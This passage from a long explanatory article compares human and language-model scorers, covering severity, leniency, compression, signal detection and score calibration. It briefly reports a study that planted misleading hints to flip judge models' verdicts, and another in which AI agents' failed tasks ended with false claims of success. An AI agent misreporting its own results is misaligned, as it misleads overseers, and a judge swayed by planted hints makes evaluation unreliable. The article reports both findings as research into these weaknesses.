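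The variance between scorers rose from 0.25 on the first task to 6.34 on the second, almost as large as the variance between teachers (7.08). Yang and colleagues think this is because the second task needs more interpretation. The figure doesn't show how much scorers in general disagree, because there were only five scorers and most of the variance came from GPT-4. The other machine scorer was of a type that learns from many answers people have already scored, which probably keeps such scorers close to human standards, while GPT-4 had the rubric and three scored examples for each task.

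The choice of video made almost no difference. Its variance was 0.02 on the first task and zero on the second, so the leniency wasn't due to one easy video.

### Putting language models on a human scale

Hate speech research is a good place to compare people with language models because it already had a Rasch scale based on human ratings. More than 11,000 people had rated about 50,000 social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) kept the comment and question estimates from those human ratings fixed and estimated only the severity and thresholds of nine language models.

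All nine models were less severe than the median person. On this scale, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a less severe scorer gives higher scores but is harsher on the comment's writer. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, so they were less likely to call comments hateful (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity).

A model's average severity hides differences between questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of a model and a question, and 30 of the 90 pairings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models were more likely than expected to answer yes when asked whether a comment is hate speech, but most were less likely to do so on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The researchers suggest that the models interpret the questions about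 extreme content more literally than people do, but apply the general label more broadly.

The thresholds also showed a problem with the answer options. It should take a more hateful comment to get "strongly agree" than "agree", so the thresholds should rise with each step. When the researchers built a scale from the language models' answers alone, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, so some answer options were never the most likely choice for any comment. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), so someone who checked only agreement would have missed the problem there.

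Severity depended on the prompt here too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. The effect was much larger in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), where switching between two scoring protocols changed four models' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. The changes were so uneven that the models' ranking from strict to lenient under one protocol doesn't hold under the other.

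Rasch models can also show whether people and language models find the same work hard to score. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of news summaries and another to 17 language models' ratings. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. They also calculated how far the ratings of each summary were from each Rasch model's predictions. These errors correlated at only 0.15 between people and language models.

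The mismatch depended on the criterion. When judging whether a summary was consistent with the article, 75% of cases were hard for the language models and 51% were hard for the people, where "hard" means an above-median error within each group. For coherence, the shares were 35% for the models and 57% for the people. These errors are what remains after correcting for severity. The language models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but dropping the smallest ones didn't bring the errors closer to the human ones.

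### Bridge: one hidden score for people and language models

Fitting separate models to people and language models leaves open how to convert one set of scores into the other. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a single model, called Bridge, that connects them. It assumes that each piece of work has a hidden score that reflects human preferences, and that the language model's hidden score is related to it like this:

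language model's hidden score = β × human hidden score + γ × features of the work

The number β stretches or compresses the human scale. The features can include length or tone, and γ measures how much more the language model rewards or penalises them than people do. Separate cut-offs for people and the language model turn the hidden scores into ratings. A strict scorer has high cut-offs, so Bridge can represent differences in strictness as well as spread.

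Nobody can observe a hidden score, so the researchers estimate it from the probability that the language model gives each possible score. They get these probabilities directly from the model's output or by asking it 50 times. They then calculate the hidden score and cut-offs that best reproduce the probabilities. Finally, they use the hidden scores and the features to predict a sample of human ratings, which gives β, γ and the human cut-offs.

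They tested Bridge with six language models on two collections of chatbot answers. With between 20 and 320 human ratings, it predicted new human ratings better than the language models' raw scores did, even without any features. On one collection it also beat a simpler regression on the raw probabilities. (Using a small set of human scores in this way is a form of calibration on an anchor set.)

Compared with people, all six language models gave lower scores to longer answers in both collections, although earlier research had found that language models favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues think the results differ because they compared individual answers, while the earlier work compared averages for whole systems. They also warn that their results are associations. Long answers may differ from short ones in other ways, and leaving out an important feature could distort the estimates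 for the others.

Bridge has no severity term for individual human raters. It treats human ratings as the standard to match, so if the raters were strict, the language model's corrected scores will be strict too.

### Correcting the human scores

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish dealt with this weakness by applying a Rasch model to the human ratings. They reanalysed data that OpenAI had collected to compare 19 sources of news summaries, most of them AI systems. Fifteen trained people had rated the summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Weighted kappa between two people rating the same summary was only 0.31 to 0.50, partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale.

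Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe. Rater 10 was severe and also used the middle of the scale unusually often. Correcting for these differences changed the ranking of the AI systems. By average rating, T5 ranked first, a system trained on summaries from the same news source second, and a system trained on human feedback third. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and even the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient people rated them.

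Two features of the study give reason to doubt that explanation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so much of their severity should already have cancelled out when the systems were compared. The researchers also fitted a separate Rasch model for each system, and a joint model with system as a facet couldn't be estimated. Each separate model has its own zero point, so part of the change in ranking may come from misaligned zeros. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say it needs repeating with more ratings and more criteria.

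The broader case for checking human scores is stronger because, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out, AI companies often hire crowd workers or temporary experts, who may have less training and motivation than the career markers at large testing organisations. But training doesn't always remove differences in severity. The 18 raters of the German test were extensively trained, and the strictest and most lenient still differed by 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range between the strongest and weakest test takers.

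## Does a stricter or more lenient scorer judge worse?

People often treat a difference in average scores as a verdict on one of the scorers. When a model scores higher than the experts do, the argument usually has three premises:

1. The experts' average is the right level for the work.
2. A scorer whose average differs from the right level is making an error.
3. A scorer who makes this error is worse at judging quality.

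The conclusion is that the lenient model in the ten-essay example judges worse than the examiner. Replacing "average" with "spread" gives the same argument against compressed scores. The counterpart argument is that the stricter of two scorers must be the better judge because strictness is a sign of rigour.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five models' scores with those of human experts on 302 answers. Four models were lenient, and GPT-5.4 was slightly strict, by about 1%. The paper names GPT-5.4 the best judge, mainly because its scores were closest to the experts' (an average gap of 10.2 percentage points). It also counts the strictness in GPT-5.4's favour, because giving too much credit is "the more dangerous failure mode" in quality control. That may well be true, but a scorer can avoid giving too much credit without being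 any better at telling good answers from bad.

### Is the experts' level the right one?

Experienced human raters can be far too generous. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) cites research in which 60% to 70% of employees got one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. At the drug company Merck in the 1980s, most employees got one of the top five of thirteen ratings. A model that matched the average of such ratings would only have copied the managers' generosity.

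Whether raters look lenient also depends on what their scores are compared with. In *Rating Delay* (Tallarigo, 1988), 293 people, nearly all students, watched short videotaped lectures and rated the lecturers from 1 to 5. The average rater was neither lenient nor severe relative to the middle of the scale, but most raters were severe relative to experts' scores for the same lectures.

Those expert scores had better evidence behind them than most. Drama students had acted out lectures that the researchers had scripted to be good or bad in particular ways, and the experts' average ratings had a median correlation of .84 with the intended scores. But a correlation doesn't test whether scores are too high or too low overall, so a panel can rank work well without establishing the right level.

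### Separating the standard from the judgement

Suppose we know which work is good. Scorer A passes 84% of the good work and 31% of the bad, while scorer B passes 69% of the good and 16% of the bad. A is more lenient, but it isn't obvious which is the better judge.

Signal detection theory was developed for questions like this. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether people could hear a faint tone. Applied to scoring, it assumes that each piece of work makes an impression on the scorer. Good work makes a better impression on average, but some bad work makes a better impression than some good work. The scorer passes any piece whose impression is above a cut-off, called the criterion.

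Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for two separate quantities:

d′ = z(share of good work passed) − z(share of bad work passed)

c = −½ × [z(share of good work passed) + z(share of bad work passed)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(84%) is about 1.0 and z(31%) is about −0.5. The first quantity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions of good and bad work. It measures how well the scorer can tell them apart, which the theory calls sensitivity. The second, c, is how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between the two averages.

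d′ is 1.5 for both scorers (1.0 + 0.5 for A and 0.5 + 1.0 for B), so they discriminate equally well and differ only in their standards. The table adds a third scorer, C, and gives the overall pass rate when half the work is good.

| Scorer | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Overall pass rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 31% | 57.5% | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| B | 69% | 16% | 42.5% | 1.5 | +0.25 |
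| C | 52% | 33% | 42.5% | 0.5 | +0.20 |

B and C have the same pass rate, so a comparison of levels would find no difference between them. Yet C is a much worse judge. If B were the expert, the usual argument would favour C over A, although A is as good a judge as B. (The theory calls any criterion above the midpoint conservative, even without a reference scorer.)

The percentage of correct verdicts doesn't separate the two quantities either. When half the work is good, A and B are each right 76.5% of the time. When 80% of the work is good, A is right 81% of the time and B 72%. When only 20% is good, the figures are reversed. The lenient scorer will therefore get a higher percentage right on a test made up mostly of good work, even if the two are equally able.

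Confusing the two quantities once caused trouble in medicine. In 1949, the president of a radiologists' society pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that these disagreements seemed mysterious until researchers found that they arose partly because radiologists used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to examine every image with a lenient criterion first, and to re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion.

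d′ can mislead because it assumes that a scorer's impressions of good and bad work are equally spread out. If impressions of good work vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the same scorer would have a d′ of 1.17 with A's criterion and 1.33 with B's, so stricter marking would look like better judgement. Pass-or-fail verdicts can't show whether the spreads differ.

Scores on a longer scale allow a better measure, because each pass mark gives another pair of pass rates, one for good pieces and one for bad. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen good piece scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one (counting a tie as half). An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

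Suppose an independent check finds that essays 6 to 10 in the ten-essay example are good and the other five are not. The area is then 1 for both the examiner and the model. With a pass mark of 6, the model passes two bad essays and the examiner passes none, but this difference comes entirely from the model's standard. If the check instead finds that essay 3 is good and essay 6 isn't, the area is 0.88 for the examiner and 0.90 for the model, so the lenient, compressed scorer does slightly better. You can't tell from the scores alone which case is real.

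### Models with the same accuracy and different standards

Language models can differ much as A and B do. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of models, prompts and settings on classifying answers. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but on a group of "near-agreement" items, the rate of lenient verdicts ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 and two other models to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A short prompt produced lenient verdicts 81% of the time, compared with 52% for a long, detailed one. However, the models' accuracy differed more on ambiguous items, by an average of 12.7 percentage points between two models.

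*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in AI agents' decisions about whether to act. On one test of when to use a software tool, two small models had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases where using the tool was right and cases where it was wrong). One rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it most of the time, including many times when it shouldn't have.

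The researchers then changed some models' internal activity to make them more likely to act, and trained copies to behave the same way. The criterion moved in the trained copies without a significant change in sensitivity, so a model's standard can change a good deal while its ability to tell the cases apart stays about the same. Accuracy rose for models that had started out too cautious and fell for those that had started out too likely to act.

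Conversely, some models share a standard but differ greatly in ability. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. All four leaned heavily towards "human", and none labelled more than 16% of the AI messages correctly, so they look about equally bad on those verdicts alone.

The two models differed in their confidence ratings. The area under the curve was 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt, so it usually rated the AI messages as more suspicious than the human ones, even when it called both human. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.20 to 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it tended to rate the human messages as more suspicious. A different cut-off would therefore help Claude Opus 4.6 a lot but wouldn't fix GPT-5.4-mini's errors.

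### Rater errors as a guide to accuracy

Psychologists had long called leniency, halo and a narrow spread "rater errors", which implies that raters who show them are less accurate. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (Murphy and Balzer, 1989) combined the results of ten studies that had measured both these errors and accuracy, with 1,096 raters in total. It used Cronbach's four components of accuracy.

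The average correlation between rater errors and accuracy was .05. After statistical corrections, even the 90th percentile of the correlations averaged only .11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Murphy and Balzer advise against inferring accuracy from rater errors.

This is strong evidence against judging scorers by their own scores. Researchers have usually defined leniency that way, as an average above the middle of the scale, without comparing it with the correct scores. But Murphy and Balzer's result doesn't change the fact that a difference from a correct reference is, by definition, an error in level.

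Tallarigo found clearer correlations, some of them the opposite of what the word "error" suggests. More lenient raters were more accurate about the overall level, probably because most of the group was too severe. Raters with a narrower spread were more accurate about how the lecturers differed overall.

Other indirect signs may be more useful. Wind (2012), in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment*, compared the scores of 20 raters on 365 school essays with those of an expert committee. Agreement between raters and the fit of their scores to a Rasch model gave information similar to direct measures of accuracy. Both signs reflect consistency more than strictness. Accuracy here meant closeness to the committee's scores, so the study would have missed any error the raters shared with the committee.

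If leniency came from poor judgement, both should carry over from one task to another. Borman (1977) tested this in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*. Fourteen experts set the correct ratings for videotaped people doing two jobs, and 146 students then rated the same tapes. Students who rated one job accurately tended to rate the other accurately too, with a moderate correlation of .46, but leniency was consistent only within each job. Someone's leniency on one job is therefore a poor guide to their leniency on another, let alone to their general ability as a judge.

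### An experiment where the right score was known

Rilke and Sliwka's third study also compared a language model with people on a task that had a correct answer. Workers hired online typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Other people, acting as supervisors, saw how many images a worker got right on one randomly chosen page, then rated the worker from 0 to 100. The rating was supposed to match the percentage the worker got right across all ten pages. The supervisors also knew that the average worker got 42.5% right, with a standard deviation of 15.5. GPT-5-mini got the same instructions and information.

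Some supervisors also learned that the worker would be paid $1 plus up to $2 depending on the rating they gave. The table shows the ratings that the study's regressions predict for a worker with an average result.

| | Human supervisors | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a bonus | 42.6 | 42.5 |
| Rating with a bonus | 52.3 | 42.5 |
| Share of variation in ratings explained by the page result and the bonus | 27% | 99% |

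Across all workers, the bonus raised human ratings by 9.7 points for the same page result and had no effect on the model's. With a bonus, the human average was too high, so the first premise of the usual argument was false. Anyone using that average as the reference would have called the model conservative by about ten points, even though the model was right.

Without a bonus, the human supervisors' average rating was almost exactly right, and on average they also responded sensibly to the page result. Their ratings were still about 8.9 points further from the workers' true performance than the model's were (12.6 points with a bonus), because different supervisors gave very different ratings for the same result, a spread that a test of score level would not detect.

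In this study, the level of the scores was clearly a poor guide to their accuracy. But the supervisors were online workers, not experienced managers, and the task was closer to a statistics exercise than to marking an essay, so the study doesn't show that GPT-5-mini would beat an examiner at judging an argument.

The generous supervisors may still have seen how well people had worked. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, ran the original experiment and measured how much each supervisor cared about other people's earnings. They expected the supervisors who cared more to be more lenient when pay was at stake, but found no evidence of this. Those supervisors spent more time on their ratings and were more accurate.

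Kusterer and Sliwka also distinguish a rating's error from its informativeness, which is how well someone who knows about the bias could predict true performance from the rating. If every supervisor added ten points, the ratings would be less accurate but just as informative. Leniency loses information when supervisors differ in how much they add, because a high rating could then come from either a generous supervisor or a good worker. In the experiment, tying pay to the ratings tended to make them less informative. One model with a steady offset is therefore less of a problem than a panel whose members are lenient to different degrees, unless each member's scores can be corrected separately.

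### Why a good judge may use a narrower range

GPT-5-mini's ratings were also compressed, rising by only about half a point for each extra percentage point of accuracy shown on the page. A worker who got three of ten images right was rated about 36, and one who got eight right was rated about 62.

This was close to the best possible response. As Cronbach showed, an uncertain judge makes smaller errors by guessing within a narrower range, and one page is weak evidence, partly because the time limits made some pages harder than others. How far to draw the rating towards the average depends on how noisy the evidence is:

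best estimate = average + w × (observed result − average)

w = variance of true performance / (variance of true performance + variance of noise)

In Golman and Bhatia's example, true performance has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. So w is 64/(64 + 36) = 0.64. An employee who appears to deserve a 60 should get 56.4, and one who appears to deserve a 40 should get 43.6. These estimates have a standard deviation of 6.4, compared with 8 for true performance.

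Leniency can also be deliberate. If a manager thinks underrating someone is six times worse than overrating them, the best response in the same example is to add 5.1 points to every estimate. Both employees then get higher scores than they appear to deserve, about 61.5 and 48.7, but the manager's view of who is better hasn't changed.

A supervisor who simply reported the percentage correct on the page would give ratings that correlate almost perfectly with GPT-5-mini's and are 1.9 times as spread out, the same ratio as between the examiner's and the model's scores in the ten-essay example. But the supervisor would be less accurate. If the model's weight of 0.525 is right, the typical error would be about 15 points for the supervisor and 11 for the model.

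Whether uncertainty excuses compressed essay scores depends on what the scores are meant to measure. One short essay is weak evidence of how well a student writes in general, so an estimate of the student's *ability* should stay closer to the average. But a scorer judging the essay itself can read all of it, so uncertainty is a much weaker excuse for halving the spread of scores.

Giving the scorer more information would test this explanation. With four pages of results instead of one, w in Golman and Bhatia's example would rise from 0.64 to 0.88, and the ratings should spread out. Human supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment responded more strongly to the results when they saw four pages. If a model's scores stay just as compressed when it gets much better evidence about each piece of work, the compression is more likely a habit than a sensible response to uncertainty.

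### Does strictness show rigour?

A scorer who fails everything will never pass bad work, but this isn't rigour, because the scores don't depend on the work. Some real scorers are also strict for reasons that have little to do with the work. When Dong and colleagues reworded their questions so that "no" meant acting, they found that four of the 16 models tested had looked cautious mainly because they were biased towards answering "no".

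Strict verdicts can also come from suggestion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) had models judge the work of AI agents and planted misleading hints that the agent had done badly or well. The table shows how often a hint turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Test | Hint that the work was bad | Hint that the work was good |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
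| Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five tests, the models were easier to push into rejecting good work than into approving bad work. The exception was a test where most of the work passed. A harsh verdict could therefore result from a careful evaluation, or only from something in the prompt that suggested a failure.

Leniency sometimes points to careless judging. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well models judge whether AI agents had completed computer tasks, using attempts whose true outcomes were known. Most models accepted nearly every attempt, including failed ones. They relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they missed failures that ended with a claim of success. Stricter scoring alone wouldn't fix this, because the models would still rely on the wrong evidence. A smaller group,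 including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, caught more failures but also rejected more successes, as B does compared with A.

### When the wrong level is a real error

The usual argument is much stronger when experts set the standard by authority. In Estonia's twelfth-grade exam, the grade is normally the mean of two experts' scores. No further fact determines whether an essay deserves 18 points or 20, so the first premise is true by rule. A model that gives every essay two points more than the experts do has applied the standard wrongly, however well it ranks the essays. Cronbach counted this kind of error as one component of accuracy.

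A fixed pass mark has a similar effect, because scores that are too high or too low then lead to wrong decisions. Suppose A and B each judge 500 good and 500 bad pieces of work. A wrongly fails 80 good pieces and passes 155 bad ones, while B wrongly fails 155 good pieces and passes 80 bad ones. If passing bad work does three times as much harm as failing good work, A's mistakes do 545 units of harm and B's do 395. If failing good work does three times as much harm, A is the better choice by the same margin. Neither is a better judge than the other, but B may be the right scorer for safety checks and A for a first round of job applications.

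The level also matters when the score itself is the result. The rubric in the Arabic study consists mostly of faults to look for, so a lenient model's scores will understate how often the systems make mistakes, even if it ranks them perfectly.

Compression can permanently hide excellent work. OpRaise's most compressed model would turn many firsts into upper seconds, though this can be reversed if the compression is known and steady. Ties are harder to undo. The examiner gives essay 9 an 8 and essay 10 a 9, but the model gives both an 8, so no calculation on the model's scores could show which deserves a prize.

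The third premise remains the weak one in all these cases. A scorer can apply the wrong standard and still detect every difference in quality that the experts detect. Scorer C's problem, scoring at the right level but not distinguishing well between better and worse work, is harder to notice and correct.

### Evidence that could settle a case

Researchers can test scorers on work whose quality they control, as they did with the scripted lectures. For essays, they could take a good one, add a factual error or remove a step in the argument, and check whether each scorer's marks fall. Both scorers then face the same test, and neither one's marks are used as the standard for judging the other. However, planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

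Later outcomes can help show which scorer judges better. A follow-up to the payment-risk study could check which scores best predicted fraud and disputed payments, and another study could compare essay scores with students' results in later courses. These outcomes are independent of both scorers' standards, but many other things affect them. They may also be missing for cases that the scores ruled out. For example, applicants who never got the job have no performance in it to measure.

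One way to compare the first examiner with the model is to have a second examiner score the same essays without seeing the earlier marks, then check which of the two better predicts the new scores. If the model does, it is hard to dismiss as the worse judge, whatever its average score. The comparison should use correlation or the order of the essays as well as the size of the gaps between scores, because the second examiner may be as strict as the first. Two examiners with the same training may also share other biases.

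In **blind adjudication**, other experts decide the cases where the scorers disagree, without knowing who gave which score. Asking them for a new score brings back the problem of whose standard is right. It is better to have them pick the stronger of two essays, a task that, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, involves no criterion.

In the ten-essay example, the adjudicators could pick the better essay in each of the seven pairs that the examiner scores differently and the model scores the same, such as essays 9 and 10. If they nearly always prefer the essay that the examiner scored higher, the examiner is seeing real differences that the model's scores don't reflect. If their choices split about evenly, the examiner's wider range adds little except noise. Seven pairs are too few to decide this, but a few hundred essays would provide plenty.

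## Adjusting scores and pass marks for a difference in standards

Even if a model judges essays as well as an examiner does, its scores may need adjusting, depending on their use. If a school only wants to rank essays and one scorer marks them all, a constant offset doesn't change the ranking.

An offset matters for pass marks, for claims about absolute quality (such as "the average answer earns 7 out of 10") and for comparisons between years. In the ten-essay example, with a pass mark of 6, the examiner passes five essays and the model passes seven. Subtracting 1 from the model's scores makes it pass the same five.

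But the same subtraction causes a new error higher up the scale. Suppose a score of 8 earns a distinction. Before the correction, the examiner and the model both give distinctions to essays 9 and 10 only. After it, the model's highest score is 7, so neither essay gets a distinction from the model. The model is lenient on average but not at the top of the scale, so a correction that works at the pass mark can cause errors at another grade boundary.

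### Four ways to convert a model's scores

All the usual corrections start from an anchor set, a group of essays that both the experts and the model have scored. The anchor set provides a rule for converting the model's scores, and the school then applies that rule to essays that only the model has scored. Here the ten essays serve as the anchor set.

Offset correction subtracts the mean signed difference, which is 1.0.

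Linear equating gives the model's scores the same mean and standard deviation as the examiner's:

converted score = 5.4 + 1.89 × (model's score − 6.4)

The multiplier is the examiner's standard deviation divided by the model's.

Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution by converting each of the model's scores to the examiner's score at the same rank. The model gave its lowest score, 5, to three essays. The examiner's three lowest scores were 2, 3 and 4, which average 3, so a 5 from the model becomes a 3. This method can correct a model that compresses only one end of the scale, which a straight-line conversion can't do.

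Regression prediction uses the straight line that predicts the examiner's scores with the smallest squared error. Its multiplier is 1.81, which is the linear equating multiplier times the correlation.

| Method | What 5, 6, 7 and 8 become | Standard deviation | Mean squared difference from the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.17 | 2.20 |
| Offset | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
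| Linear equating | 2.8, 4.6, 6.5, 8.4 | 2.22 | 0.40 |
| Equipercentile equating | 3.0, 4.5, 6.3, 8.5 | 2.13 | 0.37 |
| Regression prediction | 2.9, 4.7, 6.5, 8.3 | 2.12 | 0.39 |

The last three methods also fix both the pass mark and the distinction mark. They look better here than they would in practice, because the conversions were set and tested on the same essays. The equipercentile conversion of an 8, for example, is based on only two essays.

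Regression prediction narrows the spread again, because the standard deviation of its predictions is the examiner's multiplied by the correlation. The narrowing is barely noticeable at a correlation of 0.95, but at 0.5 the predictions would have only half the examiner's spread. A narrower spread is sensible if the aim is the best guess for each essay, for the reason Cronbach gave, but it is a poor basis for awarding grades. If scores followed a bell curve with the examiner's mean and standard deviation, the examiner would give about 12% of essays 8 or more, but a regression with a correlation of 0.5 would give only about 1% of them scores that high.

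### Tests on new essays

A fair test applies the conversion to essays not used to set it. Sunkavalli did this with the Portuguese practice essays, using 100 human-scored essays as anchors and 400 others for the test, and repeated this with 200 random splits. In the table below, the error is the square root of the mean squared difference from the human scores, averaged over the 12 models. The last two columns are for Nova Lite, one of the strictest models, with a pass mark of 600.

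| Correction | Error (points out of 1,000) | Wrongful fails (% of all essays) | Wrongful passes (% of all essays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56 | 1 |
| Offset | 160 | 10 | 16 |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10 | 16 |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14 | 14 |

Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting, but the correlation between human and model scores may explain it better. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 and a correlation of about 0.52 with the models' scores. Any method that gives the models' scores the full human spread should have an error of about 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)) = 176, close to the 178 in the table. Regression prediction should have an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²) = 154, which matches the figure for "linear equating". So the audit's linear method was probably a regression, and equating that matched the human standard deviation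 would have had about the same error as the equipercentile method.

The method with the smallest error may not be the best one for setting a pass mark. Equipercentile equating produced as many wrongful passes as wrongful fails, so Nova Lite's overall pass rate matched the human one. With the offset, it passed 6% more of the essays than the human raters did.

Correcting the offset greatly reduced Nova Lite's wrongful fails, but 26% of essays still ended up on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration. Some of the remaining errors may be due to errors in the human scores. On one set of the English essays, where the reference scores are more reliable, uncorrected models failed between 11% and 86% of all essays despite a passing score from the second marker, compared with only 4% for the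 first marker.

Most of the benefit of an offset correction came from the first ten anchors. The average error was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. But correcting with ten anchors is risky for a model that already scores close to the human level. The differences between a model's scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of roughly 160 points, so an offset estimated from ten essays has a standard error of about 50. Nova 2 Lite's actual offset was only −23. By these figures, correcting it with ten anchors would typically raise its error from 165 points to about 171.

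Each criterion may also need its own correction. Kucia and colleagues recommend using small human-scored sets to estimate and correct offsets before trying the more expensive option of retraining a model. In their results for Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt, the average offset across six criteria was −0.66. Adding 0.66 to every score would leave grammar 0.38 points too low and make cohesion, which was nearly right before the correction, 0.54 points too high.

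### A correction for each course

Kim, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, tested calibration on 930 written answers from three courses at one university. Two instructors and ChatGPT scored each answer on five criteria, for a maximum of 15 points. Overall, ChatGPT was only 0.10 points stricter than the instructors' average. However, it was 0.44 points more lenient in the prompt engineering course, 0.50 points stricter in Photoshop design and 0.59 points stricter in AI video production, so a single offset for all three courses would have corrected little of this.

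The researchers fitted a separate regression line for each course on 70% of the answers and tested the lines on the other 30%. The average gap between ChatGPT's total and the instructors' fell from 1.62 points to 1.22. Correcting only the offset in each course only reduced it to 1.59.

ChatGPT's totals were more spread out than the instructors' average, so the narrowing that comes with regression was useful here. It barely improved the order of the answers, with the correlation rising from 0.80 to 0.81. Kim and colleagues say future work should find out whether agreement improves because a model captures quality better or because its scores move towards the middle.

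Answers near a grade boundary remained a problem even after calibration. With a threshold of 12 points, ChatGPT and the instructors agreed on the verdict for 68% of answers before calibration and 76% after. For answers within 1.5 points of the threshold, agreement rose from 61% to only 69%. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that the model should score first and that people should decide the cases near a grade boundary.

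They would also send anything that depends on the "quality" criterion to a person. The two instructors' scores on that criterion were essentially unrelated, with an intraclass correlation of −0.04. Calibration can't help there, because the instructors had no common standard for the model to match.

### Keeping scores comparable when the model changes

Calibrating each version of a model separately can remove the shifts in severity that come with updates. The largest shift in Sunkavalli's audit was a false decline of 133 points, which calibration with 100 anchors reduced to an average of 0.1 points. A school would calibrate only once per update, so its error could be larger than this average, but it would usually be within 13 points.

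The human scores on the anchor essays can be reused, so after an update only the model has to score those essays again. Detecting an update requires no human scores. In Sunkavalli's test, each new version rescored a fixed set of essays, and a paired t-test compared its scores with the old version's. With 20 essays, this method detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, and gave a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing had changed.

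Watching for changes in weighted kappa also works, but less well, and it requires human scores. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point change 77% of the time.

### Correcting an average instead of each score

Often nobody needs the individual scores. A company comparing two chatbots, for example, may want only the average quality of each one's answers. An average is easier to correct than a single score because the scoring model's random errors mostly cancel out.

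The basic method, prediction-powered inference, is an offset correction with a proper margin of error. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that the model is biased and correcting for it statistically, rather than trying to build a better model. The formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to yes-or-no labels, is:

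corrected average = model's average on all items − mean signed difference on the anchors

Suppose the model scores 1,000 essays, with an average score of 6.2, and the ten essays in the example are a random sample of them. The corrected average is 6.2 − 1.0 = 5.2, with a standard error of about 0.37. The examiner's ten scores alone would give a standard error of 0.70, and the examiner would have to score about 37 essays to match the corrected average's precision.

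A refinement stretches or shrinks the model's scores to make the best use of them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human-scored items the combined data are then worth:

effective number = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of anchors, N is the total number of items and r is the correlation between the model's and the human scores. In the example the result is about 100, because the correlation is so high. (Ten anchors are too few to rely on this. Arawjo recommends at least 30.)

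The gain is much smaller with typical models. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, the correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, so 100 anchors combined with model scores for all 977 essays would be worth about 125 to 140 human-scored essays. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a model is worth using if r² is at least 0.4, and that below 0.2 the researcher may as well use the human scores alone. Sunkavalli's models fall in between, at 0.22 to 0.31.

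Model scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human scores. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, tests on uncorrected model scores gave the most false positives when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. An offset that is the same for two chatbots cancels out when someone compares them, but a bias toward one chatbot's style remains. Because a model that agrees closely with people has little random error, even a small bias of this kind probably looks statistically significant.

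For pass-or-fail verdicts, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction:

true pass rate = (model's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

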